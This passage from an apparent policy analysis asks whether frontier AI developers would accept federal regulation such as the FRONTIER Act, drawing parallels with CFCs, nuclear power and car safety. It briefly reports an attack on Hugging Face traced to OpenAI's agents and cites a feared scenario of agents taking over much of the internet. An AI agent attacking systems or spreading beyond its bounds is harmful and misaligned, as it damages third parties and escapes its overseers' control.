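A harsher federal law also looks more likely than it did a year ago. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House from January 2027. Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The revised bill would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's reporting.

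Even so, 56 senators fall short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill and the 67 needed to override a veto. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House's March 2026 framework opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI, but the FRONTIER Act would give rulemaking powers to a new official. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. The threat of stricter rules is credible, but a company that opposes them can reasonably hope to delay them, as the strawberry growers did.

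### A few firms with different aims

Very few companies would reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so they should find it easier to organise than thousands of vegetable growers did. They also agree on some measures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, as saying that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

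AI companies disagree about limits on progress. Meta and Google, for example, responded differently to Amodei's proposals. The companies also don't lobby through a single association. CCIA, a trade association, wants one national rulebook, and in May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. It was not among the organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. The earlier draft had drawn opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

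Being few in number helped the nuclear operators, but they did not compete with one another as AI developers do. If two of the four leading AI developers slowed down, the other two could take their customers within months. A small group can reach an agreement more easily than a large one, but one company's refusal does more damage when the group is small. Competition law may also be an obstacle to an agreement.

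### A limit with nothing else to sell

DuPont could support the end of CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements. An AI developer that accepts a limit on capability has no obvious replacement to sell, because customers pay for capability. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to methyl bromide, whose makers fought restrictions. Audits and incident reports, however, add costs but leave the company free to sell its best model.

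A limit on capability might still be profitable if it applied to everyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers each earn $30 billion a year and spend $20 billion a year on better models, because whichever stopped first would lose customers to the other. If both stopped for three months, each could save up to $5 billion and keep its customers, whereas a developer that stopped alone would save the same amount but might lose much more in sales. The example ignores what the companies would have earned from the better models, but it shows how a developer could gain from a general pause without having a substitute to sell. Competition authorities might object to such a pause because customers would have to wait for better products.

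The earlier cases also differ from AI in how people learned of the danger. Lead paint had reached millions of toys and contaminated spinach had killed people before the producers asked for federal rules, and investigators could trace the harm to particular companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield used a recall of cars with faulty brakes to explain why developers may invest too little in AI safety, but a carmaker can count the faulty cars and repair them. Nobody could recall agents that had taken over much of the internet, which is Amodei's main fear. Baker Botts notes that, as of November, none of the incidents leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The attack on Hugging Face was public and traceable to OpenAI's agents, but it did little damage compared with what the company's critics fear.

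CFCs are the main exception among the earlier cases. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole, and companies accepted a rule based partly on forecasts. But those forecasts were about a slow process that scientists could measure every year, and governments tightened the treaty as the measurements came in. AI regulators may have less time to correct their mistakes. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

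AI regulators would also have less existing work to draw on. In 1966 Congress gave officials less than five months to issue the first car safety standards, which they could base on standards engineers had already written. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to issue the first minimum requirements, and developers would have at least a year before they had to publish frameworks that met them. The officials would have to rely mainly on safety frameworks that developers had written for themselves.
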